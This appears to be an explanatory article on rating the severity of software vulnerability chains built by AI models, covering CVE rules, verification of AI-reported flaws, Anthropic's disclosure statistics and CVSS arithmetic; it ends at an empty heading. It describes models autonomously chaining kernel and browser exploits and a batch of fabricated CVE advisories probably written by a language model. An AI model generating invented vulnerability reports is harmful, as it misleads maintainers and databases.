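# Scoring the severity of AI-discovered vulnerability chains for policy decisions

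## What a vulnerability chain is and what a severity score has to answer

A vulnerability chain is two or more software flaws that an attacker uses in sequence, each making the next possible or more harmful. Together they let the attacker do something that no single flaw allows, such as taking over a computer when its owner only opens a web page. Security teams rate the severity of flaws to decide which to fix first, but the usual ratings apply to one flaw at a time and work poorly for chains. This was mostly a technical problem until 2026, when AI models began to build chains with little or no human help and officials had to decide what a severe chain implied about the model that built it.

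### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should prevent. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it harms confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system keeps running), or lets someone break a security policy.

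An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability or a chain. Finding a flaw and exploiting it can be very different tasks, so a report that a model found a flaw is a weaker claim than a report that it exploited one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, reports that the company's model found memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that an attacker could trigger many of them remotely. Even after several thousand scans, the model could not exploit any of the remotely triggerable flaws, because the kernel has several layers of defence.

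A zero-day is a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about. An N-day is one that the maintainer has disclosed and patched, but it remains exploitable on any machine without the patch. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-4747. The CVE Program authorises organisations, often the software's supplier, to issue these identifiers. They should give separate CVEs to flaws that can be fixed independently, and a single CVE to conditions that cause harm only in combination. A chain therefore has no CVE of its own, only the CVEs of its links. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD as two bugs: a missing check that is normally harmless, and a faulty write that an attacker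 can reach only through the missing check. Under the CVE Program's rule, this probably counts as one vulnerability rather than a chain.

Chaining is an old practice. In 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that well-resourced intruders were chaining vulnerabilities in attacks on government networks, critical infrastructure and elections organisations, and called the tactic common (CISA, 2020). SC Media's *Attacks on Ivanti appliances demonstrate danger of chained exploits* describes two later chains against Ivanti's network equipment. One joined three CVEs and the other joined two, and CVE-2024-8963 appeared in both. Fixing a shared flaw like this can break more than one chain, but a rating of the flaw by itself doesn't count that benefit.

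### A browser chain, by its effects

Web pages run untrusted code, so browser makers plan for a page taking control of the part of the browser that displays it. Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* explains how Chrome does this. Chrome draws pages, runs scripts and decodes media in sandboxes, which are confined processes with few rights over the rest of the machine. It keeps data from different sites in different sandboxes, and one central process runs unconfined. As a result, most Chrome exploits need at least two bugs, one to run code inside a sandbox and one to escape it. Full control of the machine commonly requires another bug in the operating system.

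The attack begins when the victim opens a web page. A flaw in the renderer, the process that draws the page, lets the attacker run code there, but that process should not be able to open the victim's files or read the victim's banking session in another tab. A second flaw lets the code escape the sandbox and gain roughly the rights of an ordinary application. An ordinary application still cannot overrule the operating system, but a third flaw, in the kernel, removes that limit and gives the attacker control of the machine.

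GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) describes a chain of this kind on Android, in which the sandbox escape gave the attacker the application privileges needed to exploit the kernel flaw. Carlini and colleagues, working with Mythos Preview, combined the same kinds of exploit in a web page that let an attacker write directly to the kernel of a visitor's machine.

Each link looks less serious on its own. An attacker with only the renderer flaw stays in the sandbox, and an attacker with only the sandbox escape has no way to use it. Under the *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a sandbox escape has critical impact but is normally rated high, one band lower, because the attacker must already have compromised a renderer. Chromium's developers have also put code execution inside the sandbox in the high band, along with kernel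 flaws that provide a way out of it. An older edition of the guidelines notes that the bugs in a chain get lower ratings than the chain does.

A recent case is CVE-2026-13813, a possible sandbox escape in Chrome for iOS that requires a compromised renderer. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-13813* lists it at 8.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is high but below the 9.0 threshold for critical. Based on the rating alone, a team with a long queue of high-rated bugs has no reason to fix this one sooner than the others.

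Links can also have much lower severity scores. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive on flaws that attackers are known to use, says that some of the most damaging attacks combined vulnerabilities rated high, medium or even low. Attackers used the lower-rated ones to get a foothold and then gained privileges step by step.

Two modest flaws in the Linux kernel can let an attacker do much more together than either would alone. According to Carlini and colleagues, a single vulnerability often permits just one forbidden act, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it. Because the kernel places its code and data at random addresses, an attacker who can only write does not know what the write will hit. Reading memory reveals the addresses but changes nothing. An attacker with both flaws can find the record that holds user privileges, then overwrite it. Carlini and colleagues count nearly a dozen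 cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four vulnerabilities into a working Linux exploit.

One response is to rate the path as well as the flaw. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), a paper on AI agents for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), gives every confirmed finding two scores. The local score is the ordinary CVSS score. The chain score adds 2.0 points if the finding opens a path to one of the network's most valuable systems, plus 0.6 for each high-risk step on the path and 0.3 for each medium-risk step. A flaw rated 5.5, which is medium, would score 9.3, which is critical, if it opened a path of three high-risk steps to such a system. The paper describes these constants as a policy choice, so an official who receives such a score should ask who chose them and for what network.

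### Four questions behind one number

CVSS is the main score that vendors such as Microsoft, Google and Apple use to report and prioritise vulnerabilities, according to *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026). Because the score is readily available, people use it to judge things it does not measure. They may want to know how bad a flaw is, how likely attackers are to use it, how much risk a particular organisation runs, or how dangerous the model that found it is. Different people need these answers, and mistakes harm them in different ways.

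How bad the flaw is matters first to the maintainer, the person or company that has to repair the software. Severity depends on what an attacker gains and how hard the attack is, whether or not anyone is attacking, and it determines how soon the fix is due. Under its older guidelines, Chromium aimed to get fixes for high-severity bugs to all Chrome users in under 60 days. Rating a flaw too low can leave one link of a working chain unfixed while the maintainer repairs less serious flaws, and rating it too high pulls the maintainer off other work unnecessarily. Overrating does more harm when a model produces thousands of reports. Carlini and colleagues had human reviewers check the most severe reports before sending them on, partly to avoid swamping maintainers.

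Defenders run the software and usually have more patches than time to install them, so they need to know how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. CISA reported in 2021 that attackers had publicly exploited less than 4% of CVEs, and that many critical flaws are complex and have never appeared in a real attack. That was before models could write exploits of this kind, so the figure may now be too low. It is still hard to dispute that severe flaws often go unexploited. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) cites research in which CVSS scores correlate poorly with actual exploitation, and adds that so many flaws score 7.0 or higher that defenders have an overwhelming number of supposedly high priorities.

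A defender who treats severity as likelihood can spend a week on flaws that nobody attacks while neglecting a medium-rated flaw that lets an attacker start a chain. SC Media describes the same error in security exercises, where the defending team often plans only for the highest CVSS ratings. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) separately estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days.

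Risk to a given organisation also depends on how it has set up its systems and what it stands to lose. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) against assessing risk from the base score alone. The base score, which is the one vendors normally publish, leaves out current threats and the user's own environment. FIRST gives the example of a product that contains a flawed software library but never calls the faulty function. An attacker cannot exploit the flaw in that product, so its severity there is 0.

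The correction can also raise the score. Gomstyn and Jonker, in *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, describe an application that requires a login by default, installed at an organisation that does not require one for administrators. An attacker there needs no privileges, so the flaw is more severe than its published score indicates. An organisation that does not correct the score may shut down a service to patch a flaw no attacker can reach, or leave an exposed system unpatched because the vendor's score looked tolerable.

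A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator may have to decide whether to restrict it. Both need to know how dangerous the model is, and the severity of the flaws it finds is weak evidence of that. For example, CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, gives anyone on the internet complete control of certain servers. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited it with no human help after the initial request. An outside research company had shown that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. The flaw is equally severe in both cases, so its severity doesn't reflect this difference between the models.

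A mild flaw can be just as informative. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested heavily for years. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit. Yet every human reviewer and automated test had missed it, which makes it better evidence of the model's skill than many flaws with higher scores. The developer and the regulator need to know the model's added capability, meaning what an attacker can do with it but not with other available tools.

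A developer can underestimate that capability and give attackers a new tool, or overestimate it and withhold the model from defenders who could have used it to find and patch the same flaws. Regulators can make the same errors, but their orders can cut off every user at once, including those still patching flaws.

### Why governments became involved, and the order of work

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the pieces of an attack and combine them into complete chains (*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Global access to Fable 5 was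 back by 1 July, according to Bove (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

A scorer or official who receives a report of an AI-built chain has six steps to follow. The first is to confirm the findings because, as *Thinking in Graphs* explains, an unproven claim cannot inflate the score if only confirmed findings enter the calculation.

1. Confirm that the flaws are real and that the chain works from end to end.
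2. Score the severity of each flaw, and then of the chain.
3. Estimate how likely attackers are to use it.
4. Judge the model by what it adds to the tools attackers already have.
5. Decide whether to act, and whether to act on the flaws, the model or both.
6. Settle any dispute with the developer over the evidence or the scores.

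## Confirming that an AI-reported chain is real before scoring it

A severity score is based on the assumption that the flaw exists. In July 2026, dozens of published CVEs turned out to describe nonexistent flaws. A new account on the code-sharing site GitHub had posted advisories for several programs, many for SQLite, a database library that developers build into other software. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds scores to CVEs, listed several as critical. The Linux vendor Red Hat gave one, CVE-2026-51302, the maximum score of 10.0.

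*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), an analysis for the security company JFrog, found that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were complete inventions, probably written by a language model. The other described a real bug with unverified details. Within a day Red Hat had cut its score for one of the nonexistent flaws to 7.6, which is still a high rating. MITRE, which takes CVE submissions from the public, then seems to have rejected the whole batch (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*).

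Berger explains that almost anyone can submit a flaw through MITRE's form and propose a score for it, and that no later step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. Someone therefore has to reproduce it to confirm that it is real, because a CVE number with a critical rating is not evidence that it is.

### The checks, in order

Reviewers can begin by checking each link separately, because one false link breaks the chain. Berger began with the easiest test, reading the source code of the version named in each advisory. The advisory for CVE-2026-51302 attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers only added in 2025, after the named version was released. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. Berger then compiled the official releases in isolated containers and ran the advisories' attack inputs unchanged, using AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports memory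 errors as a program runs. Some inputs were malformed, and the others ran normally.

This test is nearly decisive for memory flaws. Carlini and colleagues relied on the same tool, and all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox's developers after testing Opus 4.6 were real. Logic flaws, where the code permits something its design forbids, are harder to confirm because nothing crashes. The tester has to produce the forbidden result, for example by getting into an account without its password. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems, similarly requires a working proof of concept.

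A real bug is not always a vulnerability. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports how the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, graded 45 findings from an AI scanner. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can gain something from it. *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026), an essay by a specialist in vulnerability databases, gives the example of a PDF that crashes the program displaying it. The user restarts the program, and the attacker has gained nothing. The essay goes too far when it says that the Linux kernel flaws Mythos Preview could trigger remotely but not exploit are not vulnerabilities. Another attacker might succeed, or might find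 a second flaw that supplies the missing step. It is better to record such flaws as triggered but not exploited.

Trying to exploit a flaw can also correct an assumption that it is harmless. Carlini and colleagues say they might have thought from reading the code that CVE-2026-4747, a memory overflow in FreeBSD, was unexploitable, because the operating system has a defence against that kind of overflow. The working exploit showed that the defence did not cover the faulty function.

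Once each link works on its own, the tester has to run the whole chain, because two flaws that can be exploited separately may not work together. The test should start from a real attacker's position, such as a web page with no other access to the machine, and nobody should help between steps. The test should use the current release with its default settings.

Default settings matter because many flaws can be exploited only under conditions that are rare in practice. According to SQLite's page on CVEs, every past vulnerability in the library required an attacker who could run arbitrary database commands or get an application to open a malicious database file, and few real applications allow either. The developers have an interest in saying so, but a tester can check whether a particular application does.

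The tester should also record every defence that was off, because an official who sees only the word "exploit" can't tell whether the target was fully defended. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview developed working exploits for Firefox 181 times, against two for Opus 4.6 over several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the target was a test program imitating the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's sandbox or other defences. None of the 181 exploits was therefore a takeover of a normal Firefox installation, though the comparison between the two models is still informative. In the same document, they say that their exploits for previously unknown flaws ran against fully hardened systems.

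The next step is to search for earlier reports and patches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. (Glasswing is Anthropic's project for finding flaws in important software.) An earlier patch doesn't necessarily lower a flaw's severity, but it changes what the maintainer has to do and may weaken the chain as evidence of the model's ability. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to exploitation guides published by others.

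Finally, someone other than the finder should grade the result. Carlini and colleagues had a second copy of Mythos Preview review each report and judge whether the bug was real and interesting. This is useful, but a copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes. An outside firm can reproduce the flaw, and the maintainer knows best how people use the software. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, the company generally defers to the maintainer in disagreements about severity, with exceptions such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

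### The evidence file

The results of these checks belong in one file, which the scorer and the official can both use. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who report flaws in the company's own systems for the type and severity of the flaw and the technical details, and for any logs, code or proof of concept that would help staff reproduce it. A file on a chain also has to show how the links connect. At a minimum, it should contain:

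- the software, its exact version and any settings that differ from the default
- for each link, where the flaw is in the code, what the attacker needs beforehand and what the attacker gains
- working code for each link and for the whole chain, with instructions that a stranger could follow
- every defence that was off during the test, and the result with it on
- the number of attempts and the number of successes
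- any earlier reports, CVEs or patches for each flaw, with the date of the search
- the name of the model, its instructions and any help it had from people
- separate severity ratings from the finder, the outside reviewer and the maintainer, with the scoring system that each used
- who reproduced the chain, when, and who paid for the work

One of the Linux chains that Carlini and colleagues published shows why these details matter. Mythos Preview used one flaw to read kernel memory and another to make the kernel run a function of its choosing, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It built the chain without human help after the first prompt, in under a day and for less than $2,000. The file would also record that maintainers had patched both flaws more than a year earlier, and that the attack needs a permission to configure the network that most hardened machines do not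 grant. The chain is real, but a report that omitted the last two facts would alarm an official more than it should.

### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

Few developers publish their findings in enough detail to show how many are confirmed when checked. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software. The totals on 2 November 2026 were as follows.

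| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security firm examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, in the firms' judgement (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, with or without an outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
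| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which a maintainer released a fix |

The reported findings in the table are not a subset of the confirmed ones. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings to maintainers without a firm's review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. The other 1,862 were reported after a firm's review. More than 4,000 confirmed findings were therefore still waiting to be reported or had dropped out, for example as duplicates.

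The 94.2% rate comes from the candidates the firms have examined, about one in six, and the programme gives priority to findings that look critical or high severity. Nobody has shown that the unreviewed candidates are as likely to be real, so applying the rate to all 37,966 to get nearly 36,000 real bugs would be unjustified.

"Confirmed" is used narrowly here too, to mean only that the firm judged the bug to be real. The maintainer decides whether it is worth fixing after receiving the report. The confirmed total therefore includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because the attack falls outside what the project tries to defend against or the faulty code is hard to reach. It also includes bugs that someone had already reported. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

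The 629 patches cover about 12% of reported findings. The other 88% are not necessarily false, since maintainers are often volunteers with other work to do and many of the reports are recent. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported findings in 281 projects in its first count, on 22 May. By November it listed more than three times as many, in 680 projects.

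The totals can fall, so an official who quotes one should give its date. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number reported, were lower in November than in October because many findings turned out to be duplicates of one another.

Most of these flaws have no patch yet, so publishing the details would help attackers. Anthropic instead publishes a hash of a document describing each finding. A hash is a short string calculated from the document's text. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash. Each document includes the project, the place in the code, the steps to reproduce the bug, the severity ratings available at the time and a separate hash of the attack code. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether the text has changed.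 That could matter in a dispute over what a developer knew and when.

Carlini and colleagues point out that the hidden file could be empty, so a hash with no published document behind it is not evidence that the flaw is real. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash. The first day an outsider saw the hash in public is a safer date to use.

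Outside checks of the ledger, the public list of these hashes, have found gaps. In June, Garrity counted 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026). CVE-2026-4747 was missing, though the November list includes it. By September, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and questioned the company's accuracy rate on that basis. The inference is weak because an entry counts as withdrawn even when Anthropic has only edited its details and issued a new hash, and a duplicate can be a real bug. The gap between the 202 fixes in the ledger and the 421 on the dashboard at the time is harder to explain.

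### What 198 reviews can support

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but they could not be certain of the ratings because people had reviewed only 198 reports. On a scale of low, medium, high and critical, the reviewers gave exactly the same severity as Claude in 89% of those reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high ones.

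*Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, in Tom's Hardware, objected that the "thousands" were an extrapolation from those 198 reviews. That is correct, and the authors had already said so. The article was wrong to add that Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the Linux flaws it found, since that was true only of those an attacker could trigger remotely.

The main problem with the sample of 198 is how it was chosen. Anthropic sent the bugs it considered most severe to the reviewers first, so the sample shows how well Claude rated the top of the list, and later findings might be less clear-cut. If the 198 had been selected at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between about 84% and 93%, which is precise enough for a claim about thousands. It would also help to know whether the reviewers saw Claude's rating before choosing their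 own, since people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen.

Anthropic released figures in May that allow a better test. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical, and outside firms had assessed 1,752 of them, according to the company. The firms confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed, as high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 findings would include about 3,900 high or critical flaws, compared with about 5,500 at April's 89% rate. The claim of "thousands" held up, but the April sample made the ratings look more reliable than they were.

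The November dashboard compares ratings for a larger set of 1,868 findings. Claude and the firms agreed exactly on 88.0% and were within one level on 97.9%, almost the same as in April. The comparison includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it probably leaves out most of those that the firms rejected. Agreement also varied widely by level. The firms agreed with 1,079 of Claude's 1,128 high ratings but only 170 of its 302 critical ratings, lowering 110 to high and 22 to medium or low. Critical findings are the ones most likely to reach an official, and if the firms are the standard, Claude's rating was right for only a little more than half of them.

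Maintainers gave lower ratings again. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The comparison covers only the small share of findings with a published maintainer rating, and VulnCheck, which published the analysis, sells competing vulnerability information. Still, the lower ratings are consistent with Anthropic's explanation that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have, and that the outside firms take this context into account.

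Counting ratings "within one level" as agreement is also generous. *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* notes that people who work with vulnerabilities see a big difference between critical and high, or between high and medium. It also says that Anthropic did not name its scoring system, and that the same flaw can be medium under one version of CVSS and critical under another. The dashboard still defines severity only as the assessor's rating of impact, on four levels. A scorer should treat Claude's rating as a reason to look at a flaw soon, then score the flaw from the evidence file.

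### How raw counts mislead

Counts of AI-found flaws usually reach officials without any of this detail. Someone could use the same dashboard to say that Claude has found 38,000 vulnerabilities or that its work has led to 629 fixes. The first figure includes unchecked suspicions, and the second depends heavily on how quickly maintainers work. The dashboard lists findings individually, so neither figure is a count of chains.

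Counting CVEs doesn't solve the problem. In the November list, one FreeBSD finding has two CVEs, and a single advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings. Many fixes have no CVE because maintainers can repair a flaw without publishing an advisory. The invented SQLite flaws, however, would have added dozens to any count made before MITRE rejected them.

The count also depends on which software the model examines. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the first Mythos scan of curl found a single low-severity problem. People who cited that result often added that curl is among the most closely examined programs. The same model could report many more problems in neglected code.

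Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that half of the flaws Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google also rated 58% of the flaws probably found by AI as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others.

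Google's researchers think that flaws found by AI are rated as more severe than those found by people largely because research programmes tend to assign AI agents to infrastructure and other sensitive code. The data on discovery is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for AI and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. The difference does not extend to the most serious flaws, since 97% of both groups are rated low or medium.

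The overall totals need the same caution. Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but this doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous. Many of the flaws are old, and finding them makes it possible to fix them. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, though they exploited a few of these very quickly. An AI research agent called Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it by the end of the first week.

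## Scoring the severity of a chain with CVSS

CVSS rates one vulnerability at a time and has no formal score for a chain. FIRST's user guides let an analyst combine the ratings of several flaws, and the arithmetic takes a few minutes once each flaw has a score. Two careful analysts can get different answers, because rating each metric requires judgement and the rule for combining them is loosely worded.

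Scorers will encounter two versions of CVSS. Version 3.1 dates from 2019 and is still common in vulnerability records, and version 4.0 came out in November 2023. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supports both.

### The base metrics in version 3.1

To score a flaw with CVSS, an analyst makes eight choices. Four concern how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and three concern the harm. The eighth, Scope, records whether the harm crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a sandbox and the rest of the machine. FIRST gives every choice except Scope a numerical weight.

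| Metric | What the analyst decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker does not control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
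| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

If Scope is Changed, the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50.

A vector string records the analyst's choices in short form, pairing each metric's abbreviation with its value. AV:L, for example, means the Attack Vector is Local, and PR:N means the attacker needs no privileges. Anyone who publishes a CVSS score has to publish the vector too, so readers can see which choices produced the number.

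FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* treats an attack through a malicious document as Local, even if the document arrives through a link on a website, because the flaw is in the program that opens the saved file. It treats an attack on a flaw in the browser itself as Network, because the browser receives the malicious data directly.

The guide also tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the target well, including its default defences. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification for the newer version, adds that analysts need not consider how anyone found the flaw. A flaw therefore gets the same score whether a model found it in an hour or a person took a year to find it.

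Analysts may count only the harm they are confident an attacker can cause. The v3.1 guide gives the example of a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. The attacker might use the password to take control, but the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a login prompt, so the analyst counts only the loss of confidentiality, and the flaw scores 7.5. If a user already logged in to a machine can obtain its administrator's password, the analyst can assume the user will log in again as administrator. The analyst then rates all three kinds of harm High, and the flaw scores 7.8.

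This rule stops analysts from inflating scores with speculation. It also means that individual flaws in a chain can score low, because each flaw's score excludes what an attacker could do next with a different flaw.

### The v3.1 formula

When Scope is Unchanged, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the base score as follows, where ISS is an intermediate figure for the combined harm:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
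- Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10

When Scope is Changed, two lines are different:

- Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
- Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), with a maximum of 10

In both cases a flaw with no impact scores 0, and the analyst always rounds the result up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

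CVSS multiplies the exploitability weights, so a single difficult condition lowers the whole term. Each additional High impact adds less to the ISS, which is 0.56 with one, 0.81 with two and 0.91 with three. Once a chain does the greatest possible harm to one system, further steps by the attacker can't raise the ISS.

### What version 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table based on expert opinion. Its metrics, including the optional ones, allow about 15 million combinations, too many for people to rank. The CVSS committee at FIRST sorted them into 270 groups, called MacroVectors, and asked experts which group in a pair was more severe. It turned the answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which ranks chess players from the results of their games.

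Five of the committee's more than 30 members then marked the boundaries between severity bands in the ranking, such as where medium ended and high began, and the committee used the average of their choices. Within each band, the committee gave groups with similar Elo ratings the same score. The most severe combination in a group gets the group's full score, and the others lose a small amount according to how far below it they are.

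Version 4.0 also changed some of the metrics. Version 3.1 gives an attack that has to defeat address randomisation the same penalty as one that has to win a race condition, where success depends on timing and the attacker can keep trying. FIRST considers address randomisation much harder to overcome, so version 4.0 keeps Attack Complexity for defences that the attacker must get around and adds Attack Requirements (AT) for conditions such as timing. It also splits user interaction into Passive, such as viewing a malicious page, and Active, such as dismissing a security warning.

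The most important change for chains is that FIRST replaced Scope with two sets of impact ratings. One set (VC, VI and VA) covers the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and the other (SC, SI and SA) covers any subsequent system the attack also harms. For example, if a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker read files on the host computer, an analyst using version 3.1 marks Scope as Changed and gives one set of impacts. In version 4.0, the analyst rates the harm to the virtual machine and to the host separately, so a reader can see which system is harmed.

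### What the user guides say about chains

The two guides describe chaining in almost the same words. Both say that CVSS is meant for individual vulnerabilities and that their advice on chains is not a formal metric. The analyst has to list each flaw in the chain with its own score, alongside the score for the chain. The analyst may also name general types of flaw that attackers often combine with these, which warns other users without giving attackers instructions.

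If an attacker can exploit one flaw only after exploiting another, FIRST accepts a combined score. The analyst combines the least restrictive exploitability with the most serious impact from the flaws in the chain. The v3.1 guide also includes Scope. CVSS v4.0 has no Scope metric, and its guide does not explain how to combine impacts on subsequent systems.

Both guides illustrate the rule with the same pair of flaws. Flaw A lets a local user with low privileges take full control. Flaw B lets a remote attacker with no account run code on the machine as a local user, but it requires a user there to do something first, and its direct harm is low. An attacker who has exploited B meets the conditions for exploiting A, so the chain takes its exploitability from B and its impact from A.

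### The arithmetic

In version 3.1, the analyst's choices for the two flaws and the chain are:

| Metric | Flaw A | Flaw B | Chain (B, then A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Local | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | Low | None | None |
| User Interaction | None | Required | Required |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability | all High | all Low | all High |

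Putting the weights for these choices into the formula gives the scores:

| | Flaw A | Flaw B | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 1 − 0.44³ = 0.9148 | 1 − 0.78³ = 0.5254 | 0.9148 (from A) |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873 | 6.42 × 0.5254 = 3.373 | 5.873 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835 | 2.835 (from B) |
| Sum | 7.71 | 6.21 | 8.71 |
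| v3.1 score | 7.8 (high) | 6.3 (medium) | 8.8 (high) |
| v4.0 score | 8.5 (high) | 5.3 (medium) | 8.7 (high) |

The last row uses the vectors in the v4.0 guide, where B requires Passive interaction and neither flaw harms a subsequent system.

Chaining adds 1.0 to A's score in version 3.1 but only 0.2 in version 4.0, because version 4.0's lookup table puts A and the chain in the same group. Among attacks that are otherwise equally easy and harmful, this group contains those with one or two of three advantages: working over a network, needing no privileges and needing no help from a user. A needs no help from a user, while the chain works over a network and needs no privileges. The chain scores 8.7, which is the score FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives to another attack that ranks equally with it at the top of the group. A scores 0.2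 less than the chain because it is local.

That seems a small difference between a flaw that only a logged-in user can exploit and an attack that a stranger can launch from anywhere if somebody opens a malicious page. A and the chain also fall in the high severity band in both versions, so an official who sees only the bands would learn nothing from the combined score.

The sensible way to read "least restrictive" in the rule is to take all the exploitability metrics together from the flaw that the attacker uses first. This attack can't begin until a user does something, and the worked example in the guides keeps that requirement. Someone could make a larger error by taking the easiest value of each metric separately. Because A needs no user interaction, the chain would then be scored as needing none, and would get 9.8 in version 3.1 or 9.3 in version 4.0, both of which are critical.

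### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

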